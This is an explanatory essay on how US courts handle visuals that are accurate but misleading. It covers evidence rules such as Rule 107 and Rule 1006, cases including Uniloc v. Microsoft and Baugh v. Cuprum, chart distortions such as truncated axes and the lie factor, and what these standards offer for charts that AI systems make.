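# Court standards for accurate but misleading visuals, and what they offer for AI-made charts

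## Visual evidence, and how an accurate picture can mislead

Lawyers in US trials show juries many pictures, including photographs, maps, bar charts of a company's sales and animations of car crashes. Each contains a visual claim, which is a statement of fact made by a picture instead of a sentence. In principle, courts have little trouble with visual claims that are simply wrong. A harder case is a visual that is accurate but misleading, meaning that its data or depicted facts are correct but it still leads ordinary viewers to a false conclusion. US judges have a procedure for such visuals, though it is spread across several rules of evidence. People now face the same problem outside court, in charts that AI systems draw for them, and no judge screens those charts.

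The procedure comes mainly from US federal law. The US has federal courts and separate courts for the 50 states and the District of Columbia, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Handbook for Trial Jurors Serving in the United States District Courts*. Federal trials have followed one code of evidence since July 1975, and the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) contains it as amended to December 1, 2024. States have their own rules. North Carolina's, which the UNC School of Government's *Preliminary Questions [Rule 104]* (2021) summarizes, closely track the federal ones on who decides what, while California has a separate Evidence Code. A federal ruling on a chart is therefore only a fair guess at what a state judge would do.

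### Who does what at a trial

The parties are the two sides of the case. In a civil case a plaintiff sues a defendant; in a federal criminal case the government prosecutes one. Each side calls witnesses and offers exhibits, meaning the documents, objects and pictures it wants the jury to see. The other side may object. The judge rules on the objection, and the jury then decides what happened, using the testimony and the admitted exhibits and nothing else. The handbook tells jurors not to look the case up online, or even to consult a dictionary. (In a trial without a jury the judge does both jobs, which is why the rules often speak of "the trier of fact".)

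In one patent case, all of these people dealt with the same pie chart. Uniloc, a maker of anti-piracy software, sued Microsoft over Product Activation, the feature that stops users from installing one copy of Windows or Office on several computers. Uniloc's damages expert, Dr. Gemini, calculated that Microsoft owed a royalty of $564,946,803. To show that the sum was reasonable, he compared it with Microsoft's revenue from Office and Windows, about $19.28 billion, and showed the jury a pie chart with the royalty as a 2.9% slice. The percentage was correct. He added that software royalties usually average above 10%.

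The Federal Circuit's opinion in *Uniloc USA v. Microsoft* (2011) explains what was wrong with the pie chart. A patent owner may measure damages against a product's whole revenue only if the patented feature is what makes customers want the product, and Uniloc had conceded that nobody buys Office or Windows for Product Activation. The chart showed the damages as a correct fraction of total revenue, but that was the wrong total to compare them with. The comparison made half a billion dollars look modest without showing what Product Activation was worth.

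Microsoft objected to the chart. The trial judge let it in provisionally, heard the testimony, and then told Uniloc's lawyers to stay away from the $19 billion figure. Microsoft's lawyers cross-examined Gemini. Before the jury retired, the judge instructed it not to base damages on Microsoft's entire revenue. The jury awarded $388 million, according to the ABA Journal's *Appeals Court Reinstates Uniloc Win in Microsoft Case*. The trial judge concluded that none of the repairs had worked and ordered a new trial on damages, and the Federal Circuit agreed. (It had a second reason, unconnected with the pie: Gemini had begun his calculation from a 25% rule of thumb that the court threw out as arbitrary.)

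Uniloc defended the chart much as people who publish such charts defend theirs. It argued that the $19 billion figure was only a "check" on a number that Gemini had reached by other means, and that courts should presume that jurors follow instructions. The Federal Circuit replied that the check was meant to make the $565 million look legitimate, so the award rested partly on it.

Uniloc also argued that Microsoft had failed to keep objecting, but lost that point too. Objections matter because, under Rule 103, a party that wants to appeal a ruling admitting evidence must normally have objected in time and given its reason. Judges can act on a plain error without an objection, but the system mostly relies on an opponent with a motive to study the picture and a right to object to it.

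### Admissibility and weight

Admissibility is whether the jury may have an exhibit at all, and weight is how much the exhibit should count once the jury has it. Under Rule 104, the judge decides admissibility and may consider material that the jury could never hear, because the evidence rules, apart from those on privilege, do not bind the court in that decision. The rule also lets both sides contest weight before the jury, which decides how much the exhibit counts.

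A chart has to pass a fairly low test to be admitted as evidence. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters in the case more or less probable. A judge may exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403, but only if dangers such as misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value as proof. The juror handbook also warns that a judge who rules for one side on an objection is not taking that side. Anyone who publicly defends a chart on the ground that a court admitted it is therefore overstating what the court decided.

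Kaye and Stern (2025), in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter of the federal judges' reference manual on scientific evidence, observe that disputes over statistical evidence often concern its weight or sufficiency (whether it is enough to support a verdict) rather than its admissibility. In these disputes, the judge admits the study, the other side challenges it on cross-examination or calls a rival expert, and the jurors decide.

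That arrangement works well when words can undo the fault. It works less well when jurors can understand the explanation and keep the impression anyway, as both courts thought had happened in *Uniloc*. The trial judge wrote that the "$19 billion cat was never put back into the bag". That is a plausible reading of how people take in a picture, but it is a judge's inference. Nobody measured how the pie chart affected the jurors, and when someone challenges a verdict, Rule 606 bars jurors from testifying about how anything affected their votes. Judges who rule that a visual misled a jury, or would mislead one, are nearly always predicting or reconstructing a reaction they cannot observe.

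Most charts shown in court rest on the testimony of an expert witness. An ordinary witness testifies to what they personally saw or heard, but an expert, someone with relevant knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, may give an opinion about things they never witnessed, such as what a royalty should have been or how fast a car was going. Rule 702 requires the side calling the expert to show the judge that, more likely than not, the opinion will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case.

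An expert can present statistics without being a statistician. Kaye and Stern give the example of a labor economist, who can define the market from which an employer hires and compare its racial make-up with that of the new employees. Explaining why the two differ may require someone who knows more advanced methods. As a warning, they cite *State v. Garrison*, a 1978 Arizona murder case that depended partly on bite marks. The court allowed a dentist to testify that the probability of two sets of teeth being identical in a similar case was about eight in one million. The dentist did not know the formula behind the figure, only that it was "computerized", and the jury had to decide how much weight to give it.

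### False, fake and misleading

People use these three words loosely. For example, two fact-checks used different words for a chart that went viral in October 2026. The chart, titled "Daily activity over 3 months", purported to show bot activity around the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) collapsing after Ukraine bombed Russian data centers. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that the data were made up and that the graph showed a prediction rather than past activity, and its headline called the chart "fake". A day later, Gilbert's *Fact check* (2026), written for the German broadcaster DW, found significant inconsistencies and no evidence for the claim, and its headline called the chart "misleading".

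Strictly, it is a false visual because its numbers are wrong. The remedy is to go back to the source of the numbers, but in this case there was none.

A fake visual is a fabricated recording that someone passes off as real. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a civil case in a California state court, plaintiffs without a lawyer filed what they said was video testimony from a witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the face barely moved and that the mannerisms seemed to repeat. Heaton, Cleary and Navin, in *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, describe the case as apparently one of the first in which a court caught a deepfake submitted as authentic evidence. The court dismissed the suit on September 9, 2025, according to Practice Source's *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?*. The problem with a fake is its origin, even when it depicts something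 that really happened, so the useful check is on provenance, the record of where a file came from and how it was made or changed.

Neither check would have caught the chart that Georgia's Department of Public Health posted in May 2020. It was a genuine official chart of confirmed COVID-19 cases in the five counties with the most infections, and its bars fell from left to right across two weeks. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *COVID-19 Data Misrepresented by Georgia Health Department* explains that the chart ordered the days from most cases to fewest, regardless of date. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Where does Sunday take place twice a week?* takes its title from the resulting axis, which put May 2 before April 26. Cases had held steady or dropped slightly, with no clear downward trend. The department changed the chart after more than a day of online mockery and a letter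 from a state representative, and the governor's office apologized for what it called a mistake.

Two points about the Georgia chart apply to other cases. The fault was in the order of the bars, so checking each bar against the case count for its date would not have caught it. The chart could also mislead without any intent to deceive. Even if the order was a blunder, as the governor's office said, readers who glanced at the chart came away believing that infections were falling daily.

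The boundary is less clear in practice than these examples suggest. A chart is not misleading just because it favors one side. Choosing helpful facts is part of an advocate's job, and the handbook tells jurors to expect it. Whether an accurate picture misleads also depends on the question viewers are trying to answer. Gemini's pie chart would have correctly shown a reader how large a royalty would be relative to Microsoft's sales. But the jury had to decide what the patented feature was worth, and the chart was misleading on that question.

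A single visual or argument can also have more than one fault. In the *Uniloc* trial, Uniloc's lawyer asked Microsoft's damages expert whether his own figure, a maximum of $7 million, would be a royalty of about .000035% on roughly $20 billion of sales. The expert objected that total sales were the wrong base but otherwise accepted the percentage. The correct percentage is 0.035%, a thousand times larger. In that exchange, the expert challenged the misleading comparison but didn't correct the false number.

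### When a model draws the picture

An AI-made quantitative visual is a chart, infographic, map or reconstruction that a model draws from supplied data or a written prompt. Making one takes very little effort. Anthropic's *Claude now creates interactive charts, diagrams and visualizations* (March 2026) announced that Claude could build charts inside a chat and change them as the conversation went on.

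Courts have so far sorted AI material mainly by whether anyone acknowledges that AI was used. The National Center for State Courts' *Evaluating acknowledged AI-generated evidence* separates "acknowledged" evidence, such as a photograph that a party says it enhanced with AI, from "unacknowledged" evidence, which one party offers and the other suspects was generated or altered by AI. Thomson Reuters, whose institute worked with the Center on guidance for judges, puts accident reconstruction videos in the first group and deepfake videos and fabricated receipts in the second.

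The sorting helps with fakes but does much less for a misleading chart, because viewers can't tell from a "made with AI" label whether the chart's dates are in order. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence* recognizes that disclosing the use of AI is not enough. It notes that AI can clarify complex issues but can also unfairly sway jurors, so judges should weigh that benefit against the risk.

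A chart can be accurate but misleading whether a person or a model made it. Even with a correct table, a model has to choose the order of the bars, the range of the axis and the wording of the title, and the order of the bars alone made the Georgia chart misleading. If the model has only a prompt, it may also have to supply the numbers, so the chart may be false as well as misleading. Perhaps the larger difference from the courtroom is that Gemini was there to answer questions about his pie chart, whereas a person who posts a model's chart may know as little about why it looks the way it does as the Arizona dentist knew about his formula.

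### The courts' steps, in order

No single federal rule sets the procedure out as a sequence, and a judge may take several steps in one ruling. Their logical order is this:

1. Decide what the visual is for: proof of a fact, or an illustrative aid that only helps the jury understand (Rules 107 and 1006).
2. Check the picture against its data or, for an animation or reconstruction, against the evidence of what happened.
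3. Test the method, the expert and any software behind it (Rule 702).
4. Weigh its usefulness against the danger that it will mislead (Rule 403, or Rule 107 for an illustrative aid).
5. Choose a remedy: correct the visual, explain it, limit its use or keep it out.

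## Deciding whether a visual is evidence or illustration

A judge must first decide what a chart is for, because its purpose determines which tests apply. A lawyer may offer a chart to prove a fact or show the same chart only to help jurors follow a witness. Federal law now sorts visuals into three classes. Demonstrative evidence proves a disputed fact by showing it. A summary chart under Rule 1006 proves what a large body of records contains. An illustrative aid under the new Rule 107 only helps the jury understand evidence or argument and is not itself evidence.

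The committee of judges and lawyers that drafts the federal evidence rules explained the classes in its notes to Rule 107, in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, and in its notes to *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content*. In outline:

| | What the party must show | Does it go to the jury room? | What the judge tells jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrative evidence | A foundation, and that it passes the hearsay rule, Rule 403 and the other tests for evidence | Usually | Nothing special: it is evidence |
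| Summary chart | That the records are admissible and too bulky to examine conveniently in court, that the other side could inspect them, and that the chart passes Rule 403 | Usually | Never that it is "not evidence" |
| Illustrative aid | That it helps jurors understand, and that dangers such as misleading them do not substantially outweigh that help | Only if all parties consent or the judge finds good cause | On request, that it has a limited purpose; if it goes to the jury room, that it is not evidence and proves no fact |

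(A foundation is the proof a party must give before using an exhibit, for example that it fairly and accurately shows what it claims to show.)

Maine has had a rule on illustrative aids since 1993, which the federal committee used as its model. Professor Peter Murray, the rule's principal drafter, explained Maine's test at an October 2022 symposium, transcribed in *Discussions on Juror Questions of Witnesses and the Use of Illustrative Aids* (2023). If jurors draw a factual conclusion directly from a visual, as they would from a business record, it is evidence. If its message reaches them through a witness, it is an illustrative aid and should count for no more than the witness's testimony. Murray conceded that photographs are hard to classify under this test. Lawyers in Maine sometimes put a portrait of a dead person on an easel, and jurors learn directly from it what the person looked like.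 Maine's courts still treat the portrait as an illustrative aid and limit how long it stays up.

The committee amended Rule 1006 in 2024 because courts kept misreading it. Some told jurors that a summary was not evidence. Others required parties to put all the underlying records into evidence first, or refused a summary because some of the records were already admitted. The current text, in the House Judiciary Committee's edition, allows a summary whether or not the records themselves are in evidence. Jurors may therefore see a summary chart but none of the thousands of documents behind it.

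So a lot depends on the chart being fair. When the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considered requiring in Rule 1006 that a summary be accurate and nonargumentative, its chair, Judge Patrick Schiltz, resisted. According to the committee's *Minutes of the Meeting of April 28, 2023* (2023), he said that one could call anything in chart form argumentative, even accurate text messages that a lawyer had enlarged. The committee left inaccurate and argumentative summaries to Rule 403.

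### One bar chart, offered three ways

Suppose a grocery chain sues its freezer supplier, claiming that the freezers break down too often. The chain's lawyer has a bar chart of breakdowns per month over three years.

The lawyer could offer the chart as a summary of 40,000 repair records. The chain would have to show that the records are admissible and let the supplier inspect them, so the supplier could recount any month it doubted. Jurors could then take the chart into deliberations and treat the bars as proof of the monthly counts. The chart would not prove why the freezers failed unless the records also covered the causes.

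Alternatively, the chain's maintenance manager testifies from memory that breakdowns roughly doubled after the first summer, and the lawyer shows the chart as she speaks. The chart is now an illustrative aid, so the chain can show it without handing over the records. If the jurors disbelieve her, the chart gives them no independent evidence of the increase. The supplier also has a good objection if the bars show exact monthly counts, because she testified only to a rough doubling.

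Now suppose the chart comes from the supplier's files, and its engineers had shown it to managers before the sale. The chain offers it to prove what the managers saw. Jurors can see that for themselves once a witness confirms that this is the chart from the meeting. Many lawyers would call it a document, but it is evidence either way. A miscounted month would be a serious fault in a summary chart but would hardly matter here, since the managers saw the warning regardless.

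A chart that an AI model drew from a prompt, with no underlying records, could not be a summary chart. It might still serve as an illustrative aid if a witness testified to what it shows. Bloomberg Law's *AI Enters the Courtroom With New Rule Governing Illustrative Aids* (2025) suggests that litigants use AI to make such aids, and the text of Rule 107 sets no requirement about who or what makes them.

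### The ladder in the jury room

Calling a visual an illustration protects the other side only if the court treats it as one until the verdict. John Baugh suffered a severe brain injury when the ladder he was using to clean his gutters collapsed. Nobody saw the accident, and he could not testify about it. His wife sued the manufacturer, Cuprum, on his behalf. About three months before the trial, Cuprum announced that it would bring to court a new ladder with exactly the same specifications as Baugh's. Judge Hamilton's 2013 appeal opinion, *John Baugh v. Cuprum S.A. De C.V.*, describes what happened to that ladder.

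Baugh's lawyer objected that the time for exchanging evidence had ended two years earlier. Cuprum answered that the ladder was only "demonstrative" and would help jurors understand its expert's testimony. The trial judge allowed it on that basis. At trial, Cuprum used it to argue that a ladder of this design holds up under ordinary weight as long as all its feet are on the ground.

About two hours into their deliberations, the jurors asked to see the ladder. The judge at first offered only to let them look at it in the courtroom. They did so on the second day, and after twenty minutes they asked whether they could step on it. On the third morning, the judge sent the ladder into the jury room, over repeated objections, with a note that ended: "Under no circumstances are you to endeavor to reconstruct the occurrence." The ladder arrived at about 10:09, and the jury found for Cuprum at 1:48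 that afternoon.

The Seventh Circuit ordered a new trial. Baugh's lawyer had planned his case around the ladder's status, and said he would have had his own experts test it if he had known that jurors might handle it. Both sides had substantial evidence, and the jury reached its verdict soon after receiving the ladder, so the error may have been decisive. The problem was that jurors could run their own test on the ladder and nobody could cross-examine them about their conclusions, even though no one had suggested that the ladder was inaccurate.

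Howard and Barnum (2016), in *Bringing Demonstrative Evidence in from the Cold*, report that Baugh won $11 million at the retrial, and they blame the ambiguity of the word "demonstrative" for errors like this one. The different outcome doesn't show that the ladder decided the first trial, because the second trial took place four years later before a different judge, and Baugh had changed lawyers (Chicago Daily Law Bulletin, 2015).

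The word "demonstrative" does seem to have contributed. Hamilton found that lawyers and judges used it for any physical exhibit, for exhibits that give jurors a firsthand sensory impression, and for charts that merely explain other evidence. Earlier Seventh Circuit decisions had let judges send "demonstratives" to the jury room, but those were a scale model and some diagrams that the courts had admitted as evidence. The trial judge may have taken those decisions as permission to send in a ladder that had not been admitted.

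### Judge Weinstein's alternative

Nine years before that ruling, another judge took nearly the opposite approach and admitted such exhibits as evidence. In *Verizon Directories Corp. v. Yellow Book USA, Inc.*, Verizon's directories business sued a rival publisher over allegedly false or misleading advertising. Judge Weinstein (2004) heard this phase of the case without a jury. The lawyers presented almost everything on screens, including scores of what courts then called pedagogical devices, and they doubted whether these could be evidence. Weinstein admitted all of them except those he had struck out as wrong or unhelpful.

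He first sorted computer-made exhibits into kinds. The legal literature gave him four, which overlap:

- static images, such as tables, graphs and maps;
- animations, moving pictures that do not try to recreate an event;
- simulations, which do try to, and so present their creator's opinion of what happened;
- computer models, sets of formulas with which an expert tests hypotheses.

He also included easel drawings that a witness or lawyer makes in court, and "enhanced images", meaning documents or pictures that a lawyer highlights, enlarges or sets side by side. Most exhibits in his courtroom were enhanced images. In his view, whether an exhibit of any kind was evidence depended on whether it was accurate, reliable and helpful.

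He argued that a trial is a process of teaching. As cases come to turn on statistics and expert testimony, jurors have to reason to a conclusion, and hurried notes do not help them much. He thought that people used to computers were increasingly hard to confuse, and he saw no reason for appeal judges to make do with a printed transcript. Courts often ignored the line between aids and evidence anyway, and he cited Pamela Bucy's 1994 study of a sample of health care fraud cases, in which the courts had admitted such devices every time. He relied on Rule 403 as a safeguard, with somewhat stricter control when there was a jury.

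Weinstein then gave an example that weakens his own argument. In video testimony shown in his courtroom, the subtitles were red for the plaintiff's questions and the answers to them, and blue for the defendant's. He suggested that the choice could reflect a reasonable belief that the two colors influence viewers differently, and cited an article that advised lawyers to use red to attract attention and cool colors such as blue to present their own client. He warned that lawyers might sometimes manipulate the viewer's subconscious without the court being aware of it. He had no evidence that the colors swayed anybody, but if a judge can miss such an effect in subtitles that are accurate word for word, Rule 403 is a weaker safeguard than his argument requires.

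Most federal appeals courts disagreed with Weinstein, as he acknowledged. In *United States v. Janati* (2004), the Fourth Circuit wrote of such charts that "in the end they are not admitted as evidence". The Sixth Circuit, in *United States v. Bray* (1998), considered them closer to argument than to evidence, because they organize evidence the jury already has. Weinstein's support in *Bray* was a passing remark that a court might admit an especially accurate and reliable device. He also had little opposition to overcome, because both sides agreed to admit the exhibits and, without a jury, the exhibits could mislead only him.

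### What the drafters of Rule 107 chose

The federal committee sided with the majority, and Rule 107 now states that an illustrative aid is not evidence. In a May 2023 report to the committee that reviews its proposals, it reasoned that lawyers use such aids in almost every trial and no rule dealt with them. The reviewing committee then recommended the rule to the Judicial Conference (2023), the policy-making body of the federal courts. The drafters also reserved the word "demonstrative" for exhibits that are evidence, although the lawyers in *Baugh* had used it for something that was not. Readers of older opinions therefore have to check which meaning the judge intended.

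The committee was also concerned that an illustrative aid can look like proof. Murray gave the example of an elaborate computer simulation of a car crash. He said people forget that it shows only an expert's theory of how the cars collided, and start drawing conclusions from the simulation itself.

Some judges at the 2022 symposium doubted that there was a problem to solve. Judge James Teilborg could not recall encountering one in 22 years on the bench, and Judge Dominic Lanza called the draft "a solution in search of a problem". Maine's experience gives them some support, since its courts had cited the state's rule in only a handful of reported cases. Murray attributed the small number to lawyers and judges following the rule once they have one.

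The draft's requirement of advance notice was more contentious. The version the committee published in August 2022 required a party to show an aid to the other side beforehand unless the judge excused it for good cause. Murray supported notice because an artful aid can go beyond the testimony in ways the other side can't work out quickly. But trial lawyers pointed out that they and their witnesses make many aids on the spot. Lanza mentioned that witnesses in Arizona courtrooms can circle part of an exhibit on a touch screen. He also remembered staying up all night to make slides for a closing argument the next morning. Others feared having to deal with many pretrial motions or reveal their strategy.

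The committee received 130 public comments, and most of the criticism was about notice. Trial Magazine, published by the American Association for Justice, credits that trial lawyers' group and its members with getting the notice requirement removed. The committee also had a more practical reason, according to its minutes. Schiltz said the committee reviewing its proposals would block the rule if the requirement stayed. Members also thought they were giving up little, because most trial judges already required notice of aids that lawyers prepare in advance. The notes to Rule 107 now let the judge decide whether, when and how to require notice.

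A party offering a summary chart must make the underlying records available, but if the judge allows it, a party may reveal an illustrative aid to the other side and the jury at the same time. Lawyers use illustrative aids in almost every trial, so the other side is guaranteed the least time to check the most common kind of visual.

The drafters of Rule 107 were less strict than the Seventh Circuit about letting illustrative aids into the jury room. Hamilton would have required every party's consent, while the rule also lets the judge send an aid in for good cause. One committee member asked why something that is not evidence should ever go in over an objection. Schiltz replied that it does happen, and described a helpful map that jurors had used throughout a recent trial. The committee kept the exception but deleted its examples of good cause from the notes. One of those examples was a request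 from the jury, so the Baugh jurors' request for the ladder might not have been enough under Rule 107.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules also cut a paragraph that called the line between aid and evidence elusive. Schiltz agreed that the line can be hard to apply, but one member worried that judges who read that it is fuzzy would send more aids to the jury.

### The first decisions under the rule

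Glover, Patel and Yu (2025), in *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts*, counted at least 18 federal decisions that had addressed Rule 107 by September 2025. Some simply enforce the distinction between illustration and evidence. Bond Case Briefs' *Gardens v. United States* (2025) summarizes one such case, in which owners of low-income housing claimed that federal laws had in effect taken their property by stopping them from paying off their mortgages early and from ending rent restrictions. The Court of Federal Claims let the owners use charts and tables as illustrations but refused to rely on them as evidence, and saw nothing inconsistent in doing both.

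Other decisions suggest that Rule 107 offers an easier way in for a visual that might fail as evidence. Three days after the rule took effect, a New York federal court ruled on videos made of screenshots from two competing programs in *Automated Management Systems v. Rappaport Hertz Cherson Rosenthal*, a trade secrets case. The court would accept the videos as evidence if the party offering them authenticated the screenshots by proving they were genuine. Without that proof, the party could still show the videos as illustrative aids. In *Heil v. Batie Cattle Co.* (2025), a Nebraska federal judge declined to exclude an expert's computer-generated images and animations, reasoning that Rule 107 allowed them as aids. Both rulings fit the rule's text, but jurors see the same pictures either way, so much depends on whether they understand that pictures shown as aids don't prove anything.

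Glover and colleagues also discuss *United States v. Agbaje*, in which a North Dakota federal court found nothing wrong with a chart that prosecutors had used in their closing argument without first showing it to the defense. They date the ruling to August 6, 2024, almost four months before Rule 107 took effect, so it is little evidence of how courts have applied the rule.

The Federal Circuit's *Roland Corporation v. inMusic Brands, Inc.* (2025) comes closest to the ladder case. Roland had accused inMusic of infringing its patents on electronic drums and cymbals, and each company prepared a chart setting out its position for the jury. The trial judge offered to let jurors have both charts during deliberations. Roland accepted, but inMusic objected and withheld its own, so jurors had only Roland's chart. Rule 107 took effect during the appeal, but the Federal Circuit declined to decide whether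 it applied. The court held that any error was harmless because the chart did not differ materially from testimony and documents already in evidence.

That is a sensible difference from *Baugh*, where jurors could learn something from the ladder that no witness had told them. It leaves open whether a chart that repeats the evidence accurately can still change how much weight jurors give it. That concern was one of the committee's reasons for keeping aids out of the jury room.

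The same appeal shows why Rule 107 also requires parties, where practicable, to put an aid into the trial record. Roland's expert had shown jurors a video of an experiment on inMusic's cymbals, but nobody made it available to the appeal judges, who had to assess it from the transcript of the expert's testimony about it.

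## Checking a chart against its data

After deciding what a chart is for, a judge has to compare it with its data. Even if the numbers are correct, the judge still has to look at other choices, such as where the axis starts, which years the chart covers and how it groups people.

Kaye and Stern give federal judges a list of questions for checking a chart against its data, in the section "How Have the Data Been Presented?" of their chapter in the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. The questions are advice, and judges are free to ignore them. The manual's previous edition (2011) came out of the Federal Judicial Center's work educating judges, and its front matter attributes the views in it to the authors alone.

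The questions fit into a check with five steps:

1. Write down the question that viewers have to answer, and the answer the chart seems to give.
2. Trace the plotted figures to their source.
3. Compare the differences as drawn with the differences in the data.
4. Find out how the author chose the period, the groups, the benchmark and the base of any percentage.
5. Redraw the chart with another defensible choice and see whether the answer changes.

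The last step matters most. A choice that happens to favor one side proves little by itself, but there is reason to worry when the answer depends on that choice and viewers have no way of knowing that it does.

### Measuring the drawing

Kaye and Stern plot Florida's yearly rate of domestic violence crimes per 100,000 people from 2011 to 2020 in two graphs. The rate appears to fall rapidly in one and slowly in the other, but both graphs are accurate and only the scale differs. Kaye and Stern advise reading the markings on the axes and deciding whether the scale is appropriate. That is sensible, but it leaves the judge to work out what an appropriate scale would be.

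The statistician Edward Tufte's lie factor measures how much a chart exaggerates an effect. It is the size of the effect as drawn, divided by its size in the data, so a faithful chart has a lie factor of 1. Suppose a bar chart compares the values 50 and 52 on an axis that starts at 48. The bars are 2 and 4 units tall, so the second looks 100% bigger than the first. The real difference is 4%, so the lie factor is 100 divided by 4, or 25.

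With two bars there is a shortcut, because the second value cancels out:

lie factor = first value ÷ (first value − start of the axis)

Here that is 50 ÷ (50 − 48), or 25. The lie factor would be 5 if the axis started at 40, 2 if it started at 25, and 1 if it started at zero. Anyone who can read the axis can calculate the lie factor without a ruler.

*Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reproduces a Fox News chart comparing two tax rates. The second rate was 1.13 times the first, but its bar was six times as tall. The chart showed a 13% increase as a 500% increase, which makes the lie factor about 38.

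The lie factor needs a meaningful zero, and some scales don't have one. Warming from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is a 100% increase, but the same warming in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68 degrees, is 36%, so a chart of it would have a different lie factor in each unit. Starting the axis at zero doesn't help either. Correll and colleagues reproduce a temperature chart, tweeted by *National Review*, whose axis starts at 0 degrees Fahrenheit and compresses the warming trend so much that it almost disappears.

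Charts can also distort through three-dimensional pies and cones, as the Journal of Accountancy warns, or through pictures that grow in two directions, as Wikipedia's *Misleading graph* warns. Duarte's *Cheating by charting* reprints advice from Mary Eleanor Spear's book on charting. It shows one trend drawn correctly, then six more ways by stretching or squeezing the grid. Spear noted that such distortions may be planned or accidental. A logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the value instead of adding to it, is legitimate but confuses people who don't recognize it. In Wikipedia's example, 10 has a height of 1 and a million has a height of 6.

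| Distortion | What viewers may see | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Axis starts above zero | A small difference looks large | The lie factor |
| Axis runs far past the data | A real change looks flat | The same data over a narrower range |
| Plot stretched or squeezed | A trend looks steeper or flatter | The same data in a different shape |
| Unlabeled logarithmic scale | A value 100,000 times as large looks six times as large | Whether each step adds or multiplies |
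| Tilted 3-D pie | A slice covers 107% more area at the front than at the back | The percentages, or a flat version |
| Stacked cones | Segments near the point look too small | The same data as plain bars |
| Pictures scaled in height and width | Twice the value gets four times the area | Areas, not heights |
| Bars out of order | A trend that isn't there, as in Georgia's COVID-19 chart | The dates along the axis |

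### Axes that start above zero

People disagree about when a truncated axis is acceptable. Darrell Huff, who wrote *How to Lie with Statistics*, wanted every chart of positive values to start at zero. He wrote that nothing had been falsified in a line chart with its bottom cut off "except the impression that it gives".

Most later writers exempt line charts from the rule that the axis must start at zero, according to the review by Correll and colleagues. Alberto Cairo argues that a bar shows its value by its length, so cutting off the bottom breaks the connection between the two. A line shows values by position and angle, which he says a higher baseline doesn't distort. Tufte himself advises against leaving a lot of empty space below a time series just to reach zero. Chad Skelton is stricter and would start most line charts at zero, except when zero is arbitrary, as it is for temperature,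 or when a small but important change would otherwise be hard to see.

A hospital chart meets both of Skelton's exceptions. A rise in a patient's temperature from 98.6 to 103 degrees Fahrenheit is an increase of less than 5%, so it would barely show on a line chart starting at zero, but the nurse needs to see it. Stock charts can be similar because a small movement in price may mean an enormous gain or loss. In both cases the truncated axis is proper because the small change matters to the decision. In an earlier guide, Willard Brinton wrote that a chart without its zero should make the omission noticeable.

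The usual argument for line charts therefore depends on geometry, and experiments on viewers support it less than one would expect. According to Correll and colleagues, Pandey and colleagues (2015) found that people rated the differences in bar charts as greater when the axis did not start at zero. The 2015 study compared single pairs of deceptive and ordinary charts. Correll and colleagues tested more designs, in three experiments with participants recruited online.

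In the first experiment, 40 people each rated 48 bar and line charts on a five-point scale for how different two values seemed or how quickly the values were changing. The axes started at 0, 25 or 50%. Starting the axis at 25% instead of zero raised the average rating by 0.36 points, and bars and lines did not differ significantly. Most participants knew about truncated axes, since 78% correctly answered a test question about one.

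The second experiment showed 32 people bar charts that marked the missing part with a visible break or a faded base. The difference between designs was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and follow-up comparisons found no design that differed clearly from the others. Separate experiments have tested written warnings.

The third experiment is the most relevant to courts. Before rating each chart, 25 people typed in the values of the first and last bars. They estimated the change about equally well wherever the axis started, but still rated it as more severe when the axis was truncated. Reading the values did not remove the exaggeration, which weakens the argument, often made by parties accused of using a slanted chart, that the axis had clear labels anyone could read.

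I don't think that is decisive, because the samples are small, the charts had no subject, and a shift of 0.36 points on a five-point scale is modest.

The ratings also had no right answer because, as Correll and colleagues point out, how severe a difference should look depends on the subject matter. The experiments show that truncation changes impressions, but a court needs to know whether it leads people to a false conclusion. A test more relevant to a court would ask viewers a question with a correct answer, such as whether breakdowns had exceeded the limit in a contract.

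Starting an axis at zero also affects how people read a chart. Correll and colleagues cite an experiment by Witt in which people judged the size of effects most accurately when the axis spanned 1.5 standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the data are. Cleveland and others found that people saw a stronger correlation in the same scatter of points when the axes extended well beyond the data.

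Truncating an axis can also backfire. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *A Robot Performance Graph Mistake* describes a research paper whose graph compared a new algorithm with an older one. The new algorithm's line was clearly lower throughout, but the axis ran only from about 7.02 to 7.12, a range of less than 2%. Reviewers noticed and told the researchers that they no longer trusted them.

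### Choosing the numbers

A chart can have a lie factor of 1 and still mislead. Suppose an employer hires 5% of the men who apply and 1% of the women. With both axes starting at zero, a bar chart of hiring rates shows the men's bar five times as tall as the women's, while a bar chart of rejection rates, 95% and 99%, shows two bars that look nearly the same. Kaye and Stern use these percentages to show how the wording of a comparison can make a disparity sound much less disturbing. Inspecting the axis would not reveal the problem, so the check has to cover how the author chose the numbers.

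The first thing to check about a percentage is the size of its base. A Daytona Beach newspaper reported a 35% rise in armed robberies over five months, under a headline calling an increase in thefts "alarming", but did not give the counts. A rise from 17 to 23 robberies or from 850 to 1,150 would be 35%.

The choice of starting point can also make a comparison misleading. A government agency that measures its growth from its first year will report a large increase, because new agencies start slowly. Measuring from last year will also exaggerate its growth if last year was unusually poor. Kaye and Stern suggest asking for the numbers behind the percentages, but they admit that no single question will reveal every distortion of this kind.

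A benchmark helps readers judge whether a figure is high or low. An investment fund's 25% return in 2021 is less impressive next to the 28.7% return of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Funds have to show an index next to their past returns, but they may change which one. Kaye and Stern cite evidence that some funds attract investors by switching to indexes that performed worse, so anyone checking a chart that includes a benchmark still needs to ask who chose it and when.

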